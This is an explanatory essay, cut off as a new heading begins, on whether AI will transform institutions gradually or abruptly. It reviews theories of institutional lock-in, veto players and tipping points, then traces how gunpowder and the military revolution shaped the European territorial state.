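# Evolutionary and Revolutionary Technological Change, and Why Institutions Resist Rapid Transformation

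## The argument from continuity and its terms

Technological change is evolutionary when existing institutions adjust to it and keep their basic form. It is revolutionary when it replaces the basic form of an institution, or of a whole political order, within about one lifetime. Historians have credited gunpowder and electric power with revolutions, and twentieth-century forecasters expected others from nuclear weapons and the internet. Many people now expect one from artificial intelligence (AI). The usual reply, the continuity argument, is that institutions and states have absorbed earlier technologies slowly and survived them, so they will do the same with AI.

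An essayist for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, illustrates the distinction with two invented Americans who each live eighty years. Thomas Avery is born in rural Georgia in 1865. His father ploughs with mules, his mother cooks over an open fire, much local trade is barter, and he leaves school after two years to work in the cotton fields. Later he moves to Chicago, works in meatpacking and steel, and in his fifties becomes a clerk at an insurance company. By the time he dies in 1945, he lives with electric light, plumbing, cars, wage pay and the beginnings of a social safety net, and has heard of the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez lives from 1945 to early 2025 and rises from legal secretary to head of human resources at a law firm. She sees the civil-rights movement, the Cold War, the internet and the arrival of AI. But she lives her whole life with public high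 schools, cars, commercial flights, big corporations, near-universal wage labour and the same political institutions.

The essayist concludes that Avery's eighty years remade the deeper structures of economy and society and that Gonzalez's did not. The comparison is more an illustration than evidence, since the essayist chose both the lives and the dates. In Freethink's *America is going through its every-80-year reinvention*, the same three years (1865, 1945, 2025) mark the turning points of a cycle, and 2025 opens a new upheaval. Avery's life also holds more continuity than the contrast suggests. He died under the same federal constitution, much amended, that was in force at his birth, although by the essayist's account the government's work had changed from enforcing contracts and guarding borders to managing mass welfare and national infrastructure. Work and the household can therefore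 go through a revolution while the state survives, so a forecast of such a revolution is not enough to predict that the state will fall.

### The terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, together with the organisations that apply them. The economist Douglass North used a narrower definition in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993). It covers formal rules (laws, constitutions), informal ones (norms, conventions, self-imposed codes of conduct) and the way people enforce both. He described institutions as the rules of the game and organisations, such as firms, parties, churches and regulators, as the players. The wider definition is more convenient here, but North's distinction matters because a firm can reorganise in a year while the rules it operates under stay the same.

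A state is an organisation that makes and enforces binding rules over a territory and its population. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. He held that a state could be defined only by this monopoly and not by any list of purposes, so it could take on or drop pensions and schools and remain a state.

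"Political unit" is a broader term for the kind of organisation that holds final authority in a period, such as the city league, the empire or the territorial state. Particular states disappear fairly often, as Prussia did in 1947, without any change in the political unit. People who forecast the end of the state usually mean that another kind of organisation will replace it as the political unit, which is a much larger claim.

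Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, as distinct from its invention. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. In *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve gives the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer as examples, and thinks AI will probably join them. He says such technologies are widely adopted, keep improving, and lead to many new products, production processes and business structures.

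### Capability, use and institutional order

Those who argue about whether a technology is revolutionary often fail to distinguish between what it can do, how widely people use it, and what happens to the institutions around it. Each of these can change gradually or abruptly, with or without the others.

AI is an example of the gap between capability and use. American companies lead in building the most capable models, yet the United States ranked only 24th in the world in AI use in 2025, with 28.3 percent of working-age people using the tools regularly, according to Microsoft figures in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy* (2026).

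In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) give a small example from the pandemic of institutions lagging behind technical capability. In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their COVID-19 vaccine had succeeded in its final trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held the advisory meeting on emergency use almost a month later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that one cause was a rule requiring the agency to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A new kind of vaccine had been developed in under a year, but the notice rule had not changed. That delay lasted weeks, but delays can be much longer when people have to redesign workplaces before they can use a technology. The economist Will Rinehart, in testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, noted that factories took decades to reorganise around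 electricity.

### The argument in steps

Writers seldom set out the continuity argument in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A technology changes society only as far as people use it.
2. To use it to much effect, organisations have to change how they work.
3. Organisations, and the norms around them, change slowly.
4. States control territory, law and force, and so can set the terms on which people use the technology.
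5. Therefore the existing order has the time and the means to adjust, and its basic form survives.

People who agree on little else support the premises about use and reorganisation. The historian Philip Zelikow, quoted in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, describes a "long, contingent, frequently botched process" between invention and benefit, in which societies do or do not reorganise their businesses, occupations and laws. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter by the president's economic advisers, describes firms adopting a technology and then adapting their operations, and traces many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to investments of the 1970s and 1980s. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) find that generative AI has the traits of a general-purpose technology, but warn that economies have historically taken a long time to integrate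 such technologies. North is again the standard authority on the slowness of institutions, which he wrote in *Institutions* (1991) "evolve incrementally". In another paper he gave as a reason that the parts of an institutional system complement one another, so changing one alone brings little gain.

Some critics deny that a technology must be widely used to have a large impact. Nuclear weapons reordered world politics although only a handful of governments had them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, expects AI to reset geopolitics in a similar way. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the research that produces better AI systems, would need few users outside the company running it.

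Others doubt that organisations must change first. Factory owners who bought electric motors still had to rethink their factories, but an AI system able to do a whole job might require much less reorganisation. The White House economists deliberately exclude this case. The growth estimates they collect all assume that AI replaces human labour only in part, and range from about 1 percent to 45 percent added to GDP, mostly over ten years. They note that in one model the economy grows by 45 percent a year if AI can do every human task. A writer in the IMF's magazine (2025) argues that AI will need new kinds of organisation, as steam and electricity did, but that it may affect productivity sooner than they did.

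History has counterexamples to the premise that institutions change slowly. The R Street essayist gives two, the Second Industrial Revolution, which Avery lived through, and the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of England's population. With the Statute of Laborers of 1351, Parliament tried to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs. Enforcement failed, wages rose, people moved, and serfdom in England crumbled. The essayist counts this as deep change within a single lifetime. But the Black Death is a weaker precedent for technological change than it looks, because a plague removes workers without giving anyone a new tool. The essayist also says aristocratic rule took centuries to decline, and the English crown survived.

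People who doubt that states are in control usually point to companies. Amodei recalls that the East India Company, and American firms in the late nineteenth century, grew strong enough to capture the state or take on some of its functions, and he thinks AI companies could do the same. He fears that states will lose control, but his remedies rely on them rather than on another political unit. He wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, and democracies to form a coalition in which each nation keeps full authority over its own affairs.

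The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Slow institutions have time to adjust only if what they are adjusting to also changes slowly, and slow change can still fail. North himself thought that most societies in history got "stuck" with institutions that could not solve their new problems, so his work supports the claim that institutions change slowly better than it supports the claim that they cope.

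### AI as evolution and AI as a break

David Robusto's *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* (2025) described opinion on AI as divided by profession. Most economists, reasoning from historical patterns, projected manageable changes in the labour market, while leading AI developers forecast systems that could outperform people at virtually all tasks as early as 2027. The best-known case for continuity is "AI as Normal Technology" by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

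David Moschella published *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* in September 2025 with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He argues that the modern world has had about half a dozen general-purpose technologies, and that all of them brought serious problems but did far more good than harm. He doubts that AI will have as much impact as electricity alone, which gave people lighting, refrigerators, television and computers. For most consumers, he thinks, the step from offline life to the mobile internet was larger than the step from a search engine to an AI prompt. He also notes that the ideas behind AI are old, with neural networks dating to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s. He attributes the recent leap to internet data, processing power and cheap cloud computing, not to a fundamental breakthrough. He expects no threshold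 ahead, because he sees no sharp boundary between today's AI and artificial general intelligence (AI that could do all the intellectual work people do). He concludes that evolving rules and practices will manage the risks, as they did before, and that the evidence does not warrant stringent regulation. Much of this argument concerns the technology's origins, which are weak evidence about its effects, since the atomic bomb arrived abruptly in 1945 even though physicists had worked on the atom for decades.

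MacAskill and Moorhouse claim the opposite, that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI share is comparable to the human share, total research effort should surge. To convey the pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle his response in the Cuban missile crisis. People and institutional schedules would not speed up to match, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They therefore treat the slowness of institutions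 as a reason for alarm and recommend preparing beforehand, above all with safeguards against extreme concentrations of power. Amodei, an interested party, also complains that Congress is slow, and he wants mandatory testing of the most capable models, similar to aircraft certification. The forecast depends on AI substituting for researchers across most fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect less of a surge where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

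People's views on AI policy do not follow reliably from whether they expect continuity or a break. The White House economists compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and favour deregulation. The R Street essayist finds no structural transformation yet, thinks one possible, and recommends humility, which in practice includes supporting a moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. Amodei expects a break and wants binding tests for AI models, but he also wants faster approval for drugs that AI helps to find, because there he is more afraid that slow regulators will delay the benefits.

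## Why institutions resist change, and when they give way

The continuity argument depends on organisations and norms changing slowly. Social scientists have several explanations for that slowness, which imply different conditions for faster change. One is that a rule lasts because everyone has adapted to it, so a replacement has to be good enough to justify the effort of switching. Another is that powerful people profit from the rule, in which case even a much better replacement will fail until they lose power or find a way to profit from the change.

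### Increasing returns

An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The economist Brian Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, other drivers choose it too, until everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and small payments to individual drivers would probably not get them to switch.

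Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled this process in the forerunner of his article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time in random order and make one permanent choice each. Half are inclined towards A and half towards B. Suppose each person gets 10 from the technology they are inclined towards and 7 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. At first people follow their inclinations, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But a lead of 30 adopters adds 3 to a technology's value, enough to cancel an inclination towards its rival. Once B is more than 30 ahead, people inclined towards A choose B too, and from then on B's lead can only grow. The reverse happens if A gets more than 30 ahead.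 With these numbers, each technology has an even chance of taking the market, and the contest lasts 961 choices on average.

Arthur calls the result lock-in. A subsidy of 0.5 on A at the start would raise its chances from 50 to about 58 percent. The same subsidy has no effect once B is 200 adopters ahead, because even a person inclined towards A then gets 17 more from B. The better option can also lose. Suppose A is worth 10 to everyone at the start and B is worth 7, but each adopter of A raises its value by 0.1 and each adopter of B raises its value by 0.2. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 27 with as many.

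Rules and standards fit this model well, since much of their value comes from other people following them. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. A standard's long life is therefore weak evidence of its quality. Reformers do best to act early, and small incentives to individuals probably won't dislodge a mature standard. Reform can still succeed if a state orders everyone to switch together, as Sweden did when it changed from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967.

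Lock-in also has limits. Arthur notes that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of adoption level off. Two methods of spinning cotton, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because the mule, though less efficient, could handle a wider range of cotton.

Arthur traced increasing returns to high set-up costs, learning by use, the advantages of coordinating with others, and people's wish to back the option they expect to win. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), North argued that institutions have all four features. A country spends heavily to set up a court system. Its lawyers then learn the procedure, firms write contracts to suit it, and everyone plans on the system lasting. Organisations form around whatever the rules reward, and North observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good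 pirates.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that lock-in to a worse option should be rare, because investors can profit by financing the move to a better one. Critics also deny that the losers in the best-known cases, such as the rivals of the QWERTY keyboard, were better. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, grants that the objection about investors has force when firms choose products, but argues that it has none in politics, where nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. Competition among political systems is also a weak test of whether their rules work, politicians seldom look far ahead, and the designers of political institutions usually build in a bias towards the status quo.

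Pierson illustrates the importance of timing with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw raises one colour's share from a half to two-thirds, while a draw made when the urn holds a thousand balls barely changes the shares. The final mix could be almost anything, and the early draws largely determine it.

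### Incumbents and vetoes

Mancur Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) is about people who try to stop others from choosing, which nobody does in Arthur's model. Small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a noticeable share of what the group wins. In a stable country such groups accumulate, and each has more to gain from defending its share of income than from making the economy more productive. A lobby whose members are 1 percent of the population bears only about 1 percent of the damage it does to the economy. Olson therefore expected faster growth where war or occupation had destroyed these groups, and pointed to West Germany and Japan after 1945, with Britain as the contrast. But West Germany and Japan also had more to rebuild, so it is hard to tell how much of their growth came from the loss of lobbies.

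*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that groups resist change more from fear of losing political power than from fear of economic loss. A group that stays in power can tax those who gain from a new technology and compensate itself. If it loses power, it can't rely on being compensated, because the new rulers would have no reason to keep a promise to pay.

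Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, a paper based on his Nobel lecture, combines the economic and political motives in one framework. For a society of rich and poor, he draws a frontier of the best combinations of welfare for the two groups that its technology and institutions allow. Better technology or institutions push the frontier outwards, so both groups could be better off. But the society may end up at a point on the new frontier where the rich have less than before. If the rich have no tax or transfer that would bring them enough of the gains, they are economic losers and will resist. If they have such tools but expect to lose control of them, they are political losers.

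Hypothetical numbers can illustrate Acemoglu's comparison for political losers. Suppose an elite gets 10 a year under existing arrangements. A new technology would bring it 12 a year, but with a 50 percent chance that it loses power after the first year and gets 4 a year from then on. If the elite values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the status quo is worth 100 in total and the technology 84, so the elite blocks it. If the chance of losing power is only 10 percent, the technology is worth about 113 and the elite allows it. In this example, patience makes the elite more likely to block the technology. An elite that values next year's income at only 40 percent of this year's would accept the technology even with a 50 percent chance of losing power, because most of the loss would come in later years, to which it gives little weight.

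In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites are most likely to block change when they face moderate competition for power. Very secure rulers have little to fear from innovation, and rulers who face strong competition will lose office if they don't innovate. Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to nineteenth-century industrialisation, arguing that British and German landowners were entrenched enough to tolerate industry, while the Russian and Habsburg monarchies feared revolution and distrusted even railways. The economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrialisation per person sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Between 1860 and 1913, it rose from 64 to 115 in Britain and from 15 to 85 in Germany, but only from 8 to 20 in Russia and from 11 to 32 in Austria-Hungary.

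The British case is good evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, because the landed aristocracy supported industry even though industry lowered the value of land. The German case is less convincing. Prussia's king faced a revolution in 1848, as the Habsburgs did, so calling Prussia's rulers "entrenched" may reflect hindsight more than their position at the time. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that foreign threats can make rulers less likely to block change, since a backward country is easier to invade. Their examples are Russia after its defeat in the Crimean War, and Japan, where American naval pressure preceded the Meiji reforms.

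Change can stall even when nobody fears for their position. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis focuses on the people and bodies whose consent a change requires, whom he calls veto players. Suppose a policy can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, one chamber of a parliament prefers 3 and the other 7, and the policy is now at 5. Any move makes one chamber worse off, so nothing passes. If the policy is at 9, both chambers prefer anything between 5 and 9, and reform is easy. A third body that prefers 5 would make no difference, since it would accept every change that the other two accept. Reform therefore depends on how far apart the players' preferences are, as well as how many players there are.

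A technology can therefore break a deadlock without changing anyone's opinions. If it changes the effects of an old law so much that the law works like a policy at 9, both chambers will want to amend it.

### Organisations and norms

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained organisational rigidity as a by-product of selection. Customers, investors and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires repeating routines, and whatever makes routines easy to repeat also makes them hard to change. So the organisations that survive are mostly rigid. Hannan and Freeman expected their core features, such as their mission, lines of authority and basic technology, to change least. They also expected an organisation that changes its core to be more likely to fail for some time, because it has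 lost the advantage of experience.

If they are right, an industry adopts a radically new technology largely as new firms replace old ones. That may partly explain why factories were slow to reorganise around electricity. A court or a tax office has no rivals to replace it, so the state mostly cannot change this way.

William Ogburn's *Social Change* (1922), the classic account of how norms and laws respond to technology, introduced the idea of cultural lag. Inventions accumulate because each provides material for others, while customs and laws adapt only afterwards. Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring many American workers by about 1870, but courts kept older rules that required injured workers to prove their employer's fault, and most states passed compensation laws only in the 1910s. Cultural lag describes this forty-year delay more than it explains it,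 and employers' resistance is an obvious possible explanation. Ogburn also tended to assume that norms would eventually adapt to a new technology, but societies sometimes restrict the technology instead, as many governments have done with human cloning.

### Sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology. They argued that policy goes through long periods of stability and short bursts of change because legislators can attend to only a few issues at a time. Legislators leave the rest to small circles of officials, committee members and interest groups who share a favourable view of the policy. Stability ends when that view becomes unfavourable or when opponents take the issue to another forum, such as a court. Attention then brings in new participants, who attract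 more attention. In the 1950s, for example, a circle of supportive specialists ran American civil nuclear power. By the 1970s critics had taken the issue to the courts, licensing hearings and state politics, and by the end of the decade utilities had stopped ordering plants, though rising costs also contributed.

Critical junctures are periods when constraints loosen on a larger scale. Acemoglu counts European colonisation, the spread of industrial technology and the present age of AI among them. He argues that small existing differences between societies can then send them in very different directions. For example, Costa Rica and Guatemala had belonged to the same colonial kingdom, and both changed a great deal after independence. But Guatemala's institutions became much more repressive than Costa Rica's, partly because the countries started with different farm sizes and Indigenous populations.

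His statistical evidence that such differences last comes from former colonies. Where disease was likely to kill European settlers, fewer of them came, and colonisers were freer to set up institutions for extracting labour and wealth. Estimates of settlers' death rates account for 41 percent of the variation in a present-day index of the rule of law. This suggests that institutional differences can last for centuries, although the economist David Albouy has disputed the mortality figures.

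Acemoglu also describes how rulers can give way peacefully. If the poor organise and revolution becomes a real threat, the rich can promise them a larger share, but nothing would hold the rich to that promise once the threat faded. So the rich may extend the vote instead, because formal power is harder to take back than a concession on taxes or wages. A crisis can also leave a country worse off. In Syria and Libya, rulers met the Arab Spring protests with repression, and state institutions crumbled in the wars that followed.

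Norms can collapse without such a crisis. In *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), the economist Peyton Young attributes their stability to people's expectations of one another. Someone who breaks a norm alone ends up worse off, so isolated deviations die out. But if enough people deviate at about the same time, the new behaviour becomes the best choice for everyone else, and the old norm can disappear quickly. Foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries in China, then disappeared from many places within about a generation.

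Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced such collapses on a small scale. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who tried to replace it with another.

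The groups ran in five pairs. In each pair, one group had a committed minority below 25 percent, and the other had one of 25 to 31 percent. In one pair, the two minorities differed in size by a single person. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the final round an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players used the new name. All five larger minorities won over a majority. Where they made up 25 to 27 percent of the group, between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary players switched.

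The 25 percent threshold is approximate. The largest minority to fail made up 21 percent of its group and the smallest to succeed 25 percent, with none tested in between. Centola and colleagues put the tipping point for large populations at 24.3 percent, using a model in which players choose the best response to what they remember of about their last twelve encounters. Longer memories raise the figure. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 percent, in simulations of language, to 40 percent, in studies of women in leadership. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere. Their players had a financial stake in the old name but no other reason to care about it, whereas people often feel strongly about real norms. In their model, a bias towards the old convention raised the threshold only slightly, but nobody has shown that this is true of, say, a religious duty.

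### Gradual change that ends in transformation

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) that slow change between crises can transform institutions as deeply as sudden change. They describe four kinds of gradual change. In displacement, new rules replace old ones, and in layering, reformers add new rules to the old. In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes with circumstances, as when inflation erodes a minimum wage fixed in dollars. In conversion, people use existing rules for a new purpose. Where opponents have strong vetoes, reformers usually have to settle for layering or drift. Where vetoes are weak, displacement is likely if the rules are strict, and conversion if they leave much room for interpretation.

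Britain's House of Lords changed in this way. It lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, admitted life peers from 1958, and lost most of its hereditary members in 1999. No single step replaced the institution, and it kept its name. But over those 88 years, a chamber of hereditary lords who could stop almost any bill became a chamber of mostly appointed members who could usually only delay one. By the definitions used here, each step was evolutionary and the combined change was close to revolutionary, so the label depends on the period considered.

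Economic institutions may also persist even when political ones change, as Acemoglu and Robinson show with the American South in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. Slavery ended in 1865, but white landowners kept most of the land and, with the help of vagrancy laws and later the denial of the vote, a large supply of cheap labour. Acemoglu reserves "persistence" for institutions that last in their original form, and uses "path dependence" for change whose direction depends on the starting point. Elites who can't stop a new technology may try to take it over, as in Egypt, where generals became business owners.

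*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to conversion for AI, in which lawyers would apply the very old category of legal personhood to something its inventors never imagined. Courts have long let claimants sue a ship itself when its owner is out of reach, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI agent whose owner has died or is untraceable could likewise count as a person for limited purposes, so that a court could seize its operating funds.

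### Institutions suited to an earlier technology

Institutions that were a good choice when they were created can later become a handicap. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that this happened repeatedly in the twentieth century. Soviet planners could mobilise resources for known tasks and put the first satellite and the first man into space. But they lacked the local knowledge that uncertain technologies require, and the centrally controlled electronics city of Zelenograd could not match the many separate experiments of Silicon Valley. Close coordination among Japanese firms helped them refine existing processes, which were the focus of about two-thirds of Japan's industrial research. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, but Japan then stalled as the centre of innovation moved to software. France's planning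 and Italy's state-owned firms also helped those countries catch up after the war but, in Frey's account, became obstacles once growth depended on new inventions.

Frey argues that the United States did better partly because antitrust policy opened up the markets of IBM and AT&T. That policy dated from 1890, so an old institution can also suit a new technology. He worries that the country is now losing this advantage through market concentration and contracts that stop workers from joining competitors, and that China is losing its own as political loyalty displaces competence. Acemoglu similarly worries that top-down systems may fail to innovate even when their leaders want to. He cites his own study of Chinese universities, where researchers appear to choose topics to please deans and party officials.

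The declines Frey describes have other plausible causes. Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990, and the Soviet Union faced nationalist movements and falling oil revenue in addition to having poor computers. His cases also don't show that a poor fit with technology brings down a state. The Soviet Union fell, but Japan, France and Italy kept their constitutional order, and their rigidity mainly slowed their growth. These three countries are consistent with the claim that states survive new technologies, but not with the more reassuring claim that states adjust well to them.

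### Prediction and hindsight

Like most of these theories, Frey's argument is also easier to make after the fact. Veto-player analysis is the most useful beforehand, because anyone can count the players and compare their positions before a vote, but it predicts only what cannot pass. Acemoglu's comparison of payoffs would be almost as useful if historians could measure in advance how much an elite fears losing power. If they infer that fear from the elite's resistance, the explanation becomes circular. Occasionally there is independent evidence, as when the Habsburg official Friedrich von Gentz asked how the government could rule the masses if they became well-off and independent.

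Critical junctures are the hardest to identify in advance, because historians usually recognise them by the changes that followed. In 2007, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen proposed counting a period as a critical juncture if people had an unusually wide range of choice, even if the old order survived. With that definition, researchers can at least ask how often junctures lead to change.

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts how often large changes happen, but not when. If attention is scarce, public budgets should show very many tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues have found this pattern in several countries. It is useful in the same way as knowing how often a region has large earthquakes, which helps insurers even though they can't tell when the next one will come.

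The timing of a tipping point is hard to foresee. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola says that a movement at 24 percent sees little effect and its members cannot know how close they are to the tipping point. The economist Timur Kuran adds that people under repressive governments hide their opinions, which helps explain why even the opponents of communism in Eastern Europe did not foresee 1989.

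The continuity argument relies on past stability, which is better evidence of future stability in some cases than in others. In Arthur's model, each new adopter makes the winning option harder to displace, so a long record of dominance is a good reason to expect more of it. With a tipping point, a norm that 5 percent of people reject and one that 24 percent reject may look equally solid from outside. An institution's age is therefore much better evidence about a railway gauge than about a norm. For a norm, an anonymous survey of what people privately think would be more informative.

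## Gunpowder and the European state, 1400 to 1900

In 1500, Europe had hundreds of governments, including kingdoms, free cities, bishops who ruled their own lands, and leagues of trading towns. By 1900 it had about 25, almost all of them territorial states, in which a single government rules everything inside fixed borders. Many scholars credit gunpowder with much of this change. If they are right, gunpowder did much to replace the political unit itself, and the states that absorb new technologies in the continuity argument exist partly because of an earlier technology.

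The usual figures for the number of European states come from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) that the Europe of 1500 included "some five hundred more or less independent political units" and the Europe of 1900 about twenty-five. The first number is rough. Tilly later put it at 200, according to *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), and the dataset that the political scientist Scott Abramson built for *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) has 263 states in 1490. The count depends heavily on whether one treats the tiny members of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union that covered most of central Europe, as independent.

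The dates are also in doubt. The historian David Reynolds, quoted by the blog thingfinder (2022), dates the five hundred units to 1800, three centuries later than Tilly does, and counts about twenty in 1900. The difference affects how much gunpowder can explain, because European armies had been using cannon for more than four hundred years by 1800.

### The military revolution

Medieval walls were tall and fairly thin because their builders worried about ladders and siege towers. Cannon could knock such walls down. French armies with siege guns retook Normandy from the English in about a year, in 1449 and 1450. In 1494 a French army brought its guns to Italy, where it needed only hours to take a castle that had reportedly once withstood a seven-year siege. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed by earth, and with angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every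 stretch of wall. An attacker needed a much larger army to take such a fortress, and had to surround it with trenches and wait, often for months. The defender had to pay for the walls and a garrison.

Wars therefore cost more, and many of the costs continued in peacetime. Rulers who wanted to compete created permanent taxes and hired officials to collect them, and those who could not pay lost their independence. Siena, for example, began a ring of new fortifications in 1553, ran short of money and labour before it could finish them, and surrendered in 1555 to the forces of Florence and the emperor Charles V.

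Historians call this chain of events the military revolution. Michael Roberts introduced the idea in a 1955 lecture, dating the revolution to 1560–1660 and giving fortresses little importance. His version starts with Dutch and Swedish commanders who drilled ranks of musketeers to fire in turn. Soldiers needed long training for this, so it made sense to keep them on through the winter, and a standing army needed steady taxes. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), began the story around 1500 and made the new fortress the main cause of bigger armies. Abramson cites an estimate of 14,000 soldiers for France at the end of the Hundred Years War in 1453, and the historian John Lynn puts the French army of the 1690s at about 340,000. But population and trade also grew, and a king with more revenue could afford more soldiers regardless of his enemies' fortresses.

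Clifford Rogers (1993) doubted that a change spread over centuries was a single revolution. He proposed several short bursts of change, starting in the Hundred Years War. In the fourteenth century, archers and pikemen on foot learned to beat mounted knights. Better cannon followed in the fifteenth, then the new fortresses, and later larger armies and their administration. Rogers called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, as Baumgartner and Jones did for policy. His account gives gunpowder a smaller role, because the first burst did not need it. Jeremy Black instead emphasises the flintlock musket and the years from 1660 to 1710. This disagreement over dates makes the thesis harder to test, because almost any change in European government between 1350 and 1800 coincides with one of the proposed military revolutions.

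### How war built tax systems

Tilly supplied the political half of the argument: "war made the state, and the state made war". In a 1985 essay, he compared rulers to racketeers, who sell protection from dangers that they partly create. To beat rivals abroad, a ruler needs soldiers and money, and getting them means sending officials into the provinces and disarming the nobles who might resist. The officials and the army remain after the war ends, which makes the next one easier to fight. State-makers got their way only through "centuries of ruthless effort", as Tilly wrote in a passage quoted in the Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011).

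Brandenburg, the core of what became Prussia, is a clear example in Bakka (1996), *Elements in a Theory of State-Building*. In 1653 its Estates, an assembly that shared power with the prince, voted the Elector Frederick William money for an army. When the grant expired, he used the army to keep collecting the tax and then force the assemblies of his other territories to submit. Bavaria's Estates had voted their rulers about as much money at the end of the sixteenth century, but they kept control of taxation. Bavaria fought the great wars of the early eighteenth century with French subsidies and at most 20,000 men.

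The Dutch Republic, by contrast, had as many soldiers per head of population as Prussia around 1740, but was governed by an assembly of provincial Estates rather than an absolute monarch. States with the same weapons and a similar military burden could therefore have very different constitutions. Bakka counts Bavaria as a failure, but it remained a separate state until it joined the German Empire in 1871, so a state could have a weak army for a long time before losing its independence.

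Some critics, including a contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, think Tilly overrated how much force early modern rulers had at home. *From universal Christianity to the sovereign western state*, an essay in European History Online, similarly reports that historians have given up the picture of a tax-collecting state that gradually subdued reluctant elites.

Medieval kings also fought often, but most of them did not build strong tax systems. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) explains this with a model in which the threat of war encourages a ruler to build such a system only if the side with more money is more likely to win. In an invented example, two rulers each collect 10 a year, and the winner of a war takes both revenues. A ruler can spend 3 on tax reform to collect 15 instead. If luck decides the war and each side has an even chance,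 reform lowers that ruler's expected net income from 10 to 9.5, because the enemy captures the improved system half the time. If collecting 50 percent more than the enemy raises the chance of winning to 70 percent, reform raises expected net income to 14.5, so the ruler goes ahead.

The rival can now do nothing, which is worth 7.5, or match the reform, which is worth 15 minus the cost of reforming. If the rival can also reform for 3, matching is worth 12 and is the better choice. But in a divided country, where each province defends its own laws and privileges, the reform might cost 8. Matching would then be worth only 7, and the rival would do better to drop out of the competition.

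Gennaioli and Voth argue that the military revolution made money more important in war. Using data on 374 battles, they find that the side with more revenue tended to win, and that its advantage grew over time. Their theory fits Poland-Lithuania, a very large country with a weak treasury, where a single deputy could block the decisions of parliament. Its better-funded neighbours divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Money may not fully explain the battle results, however, because a government that is good at collecting taxes may also be good at choosing generals.

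### Why states beat leagues and city-states

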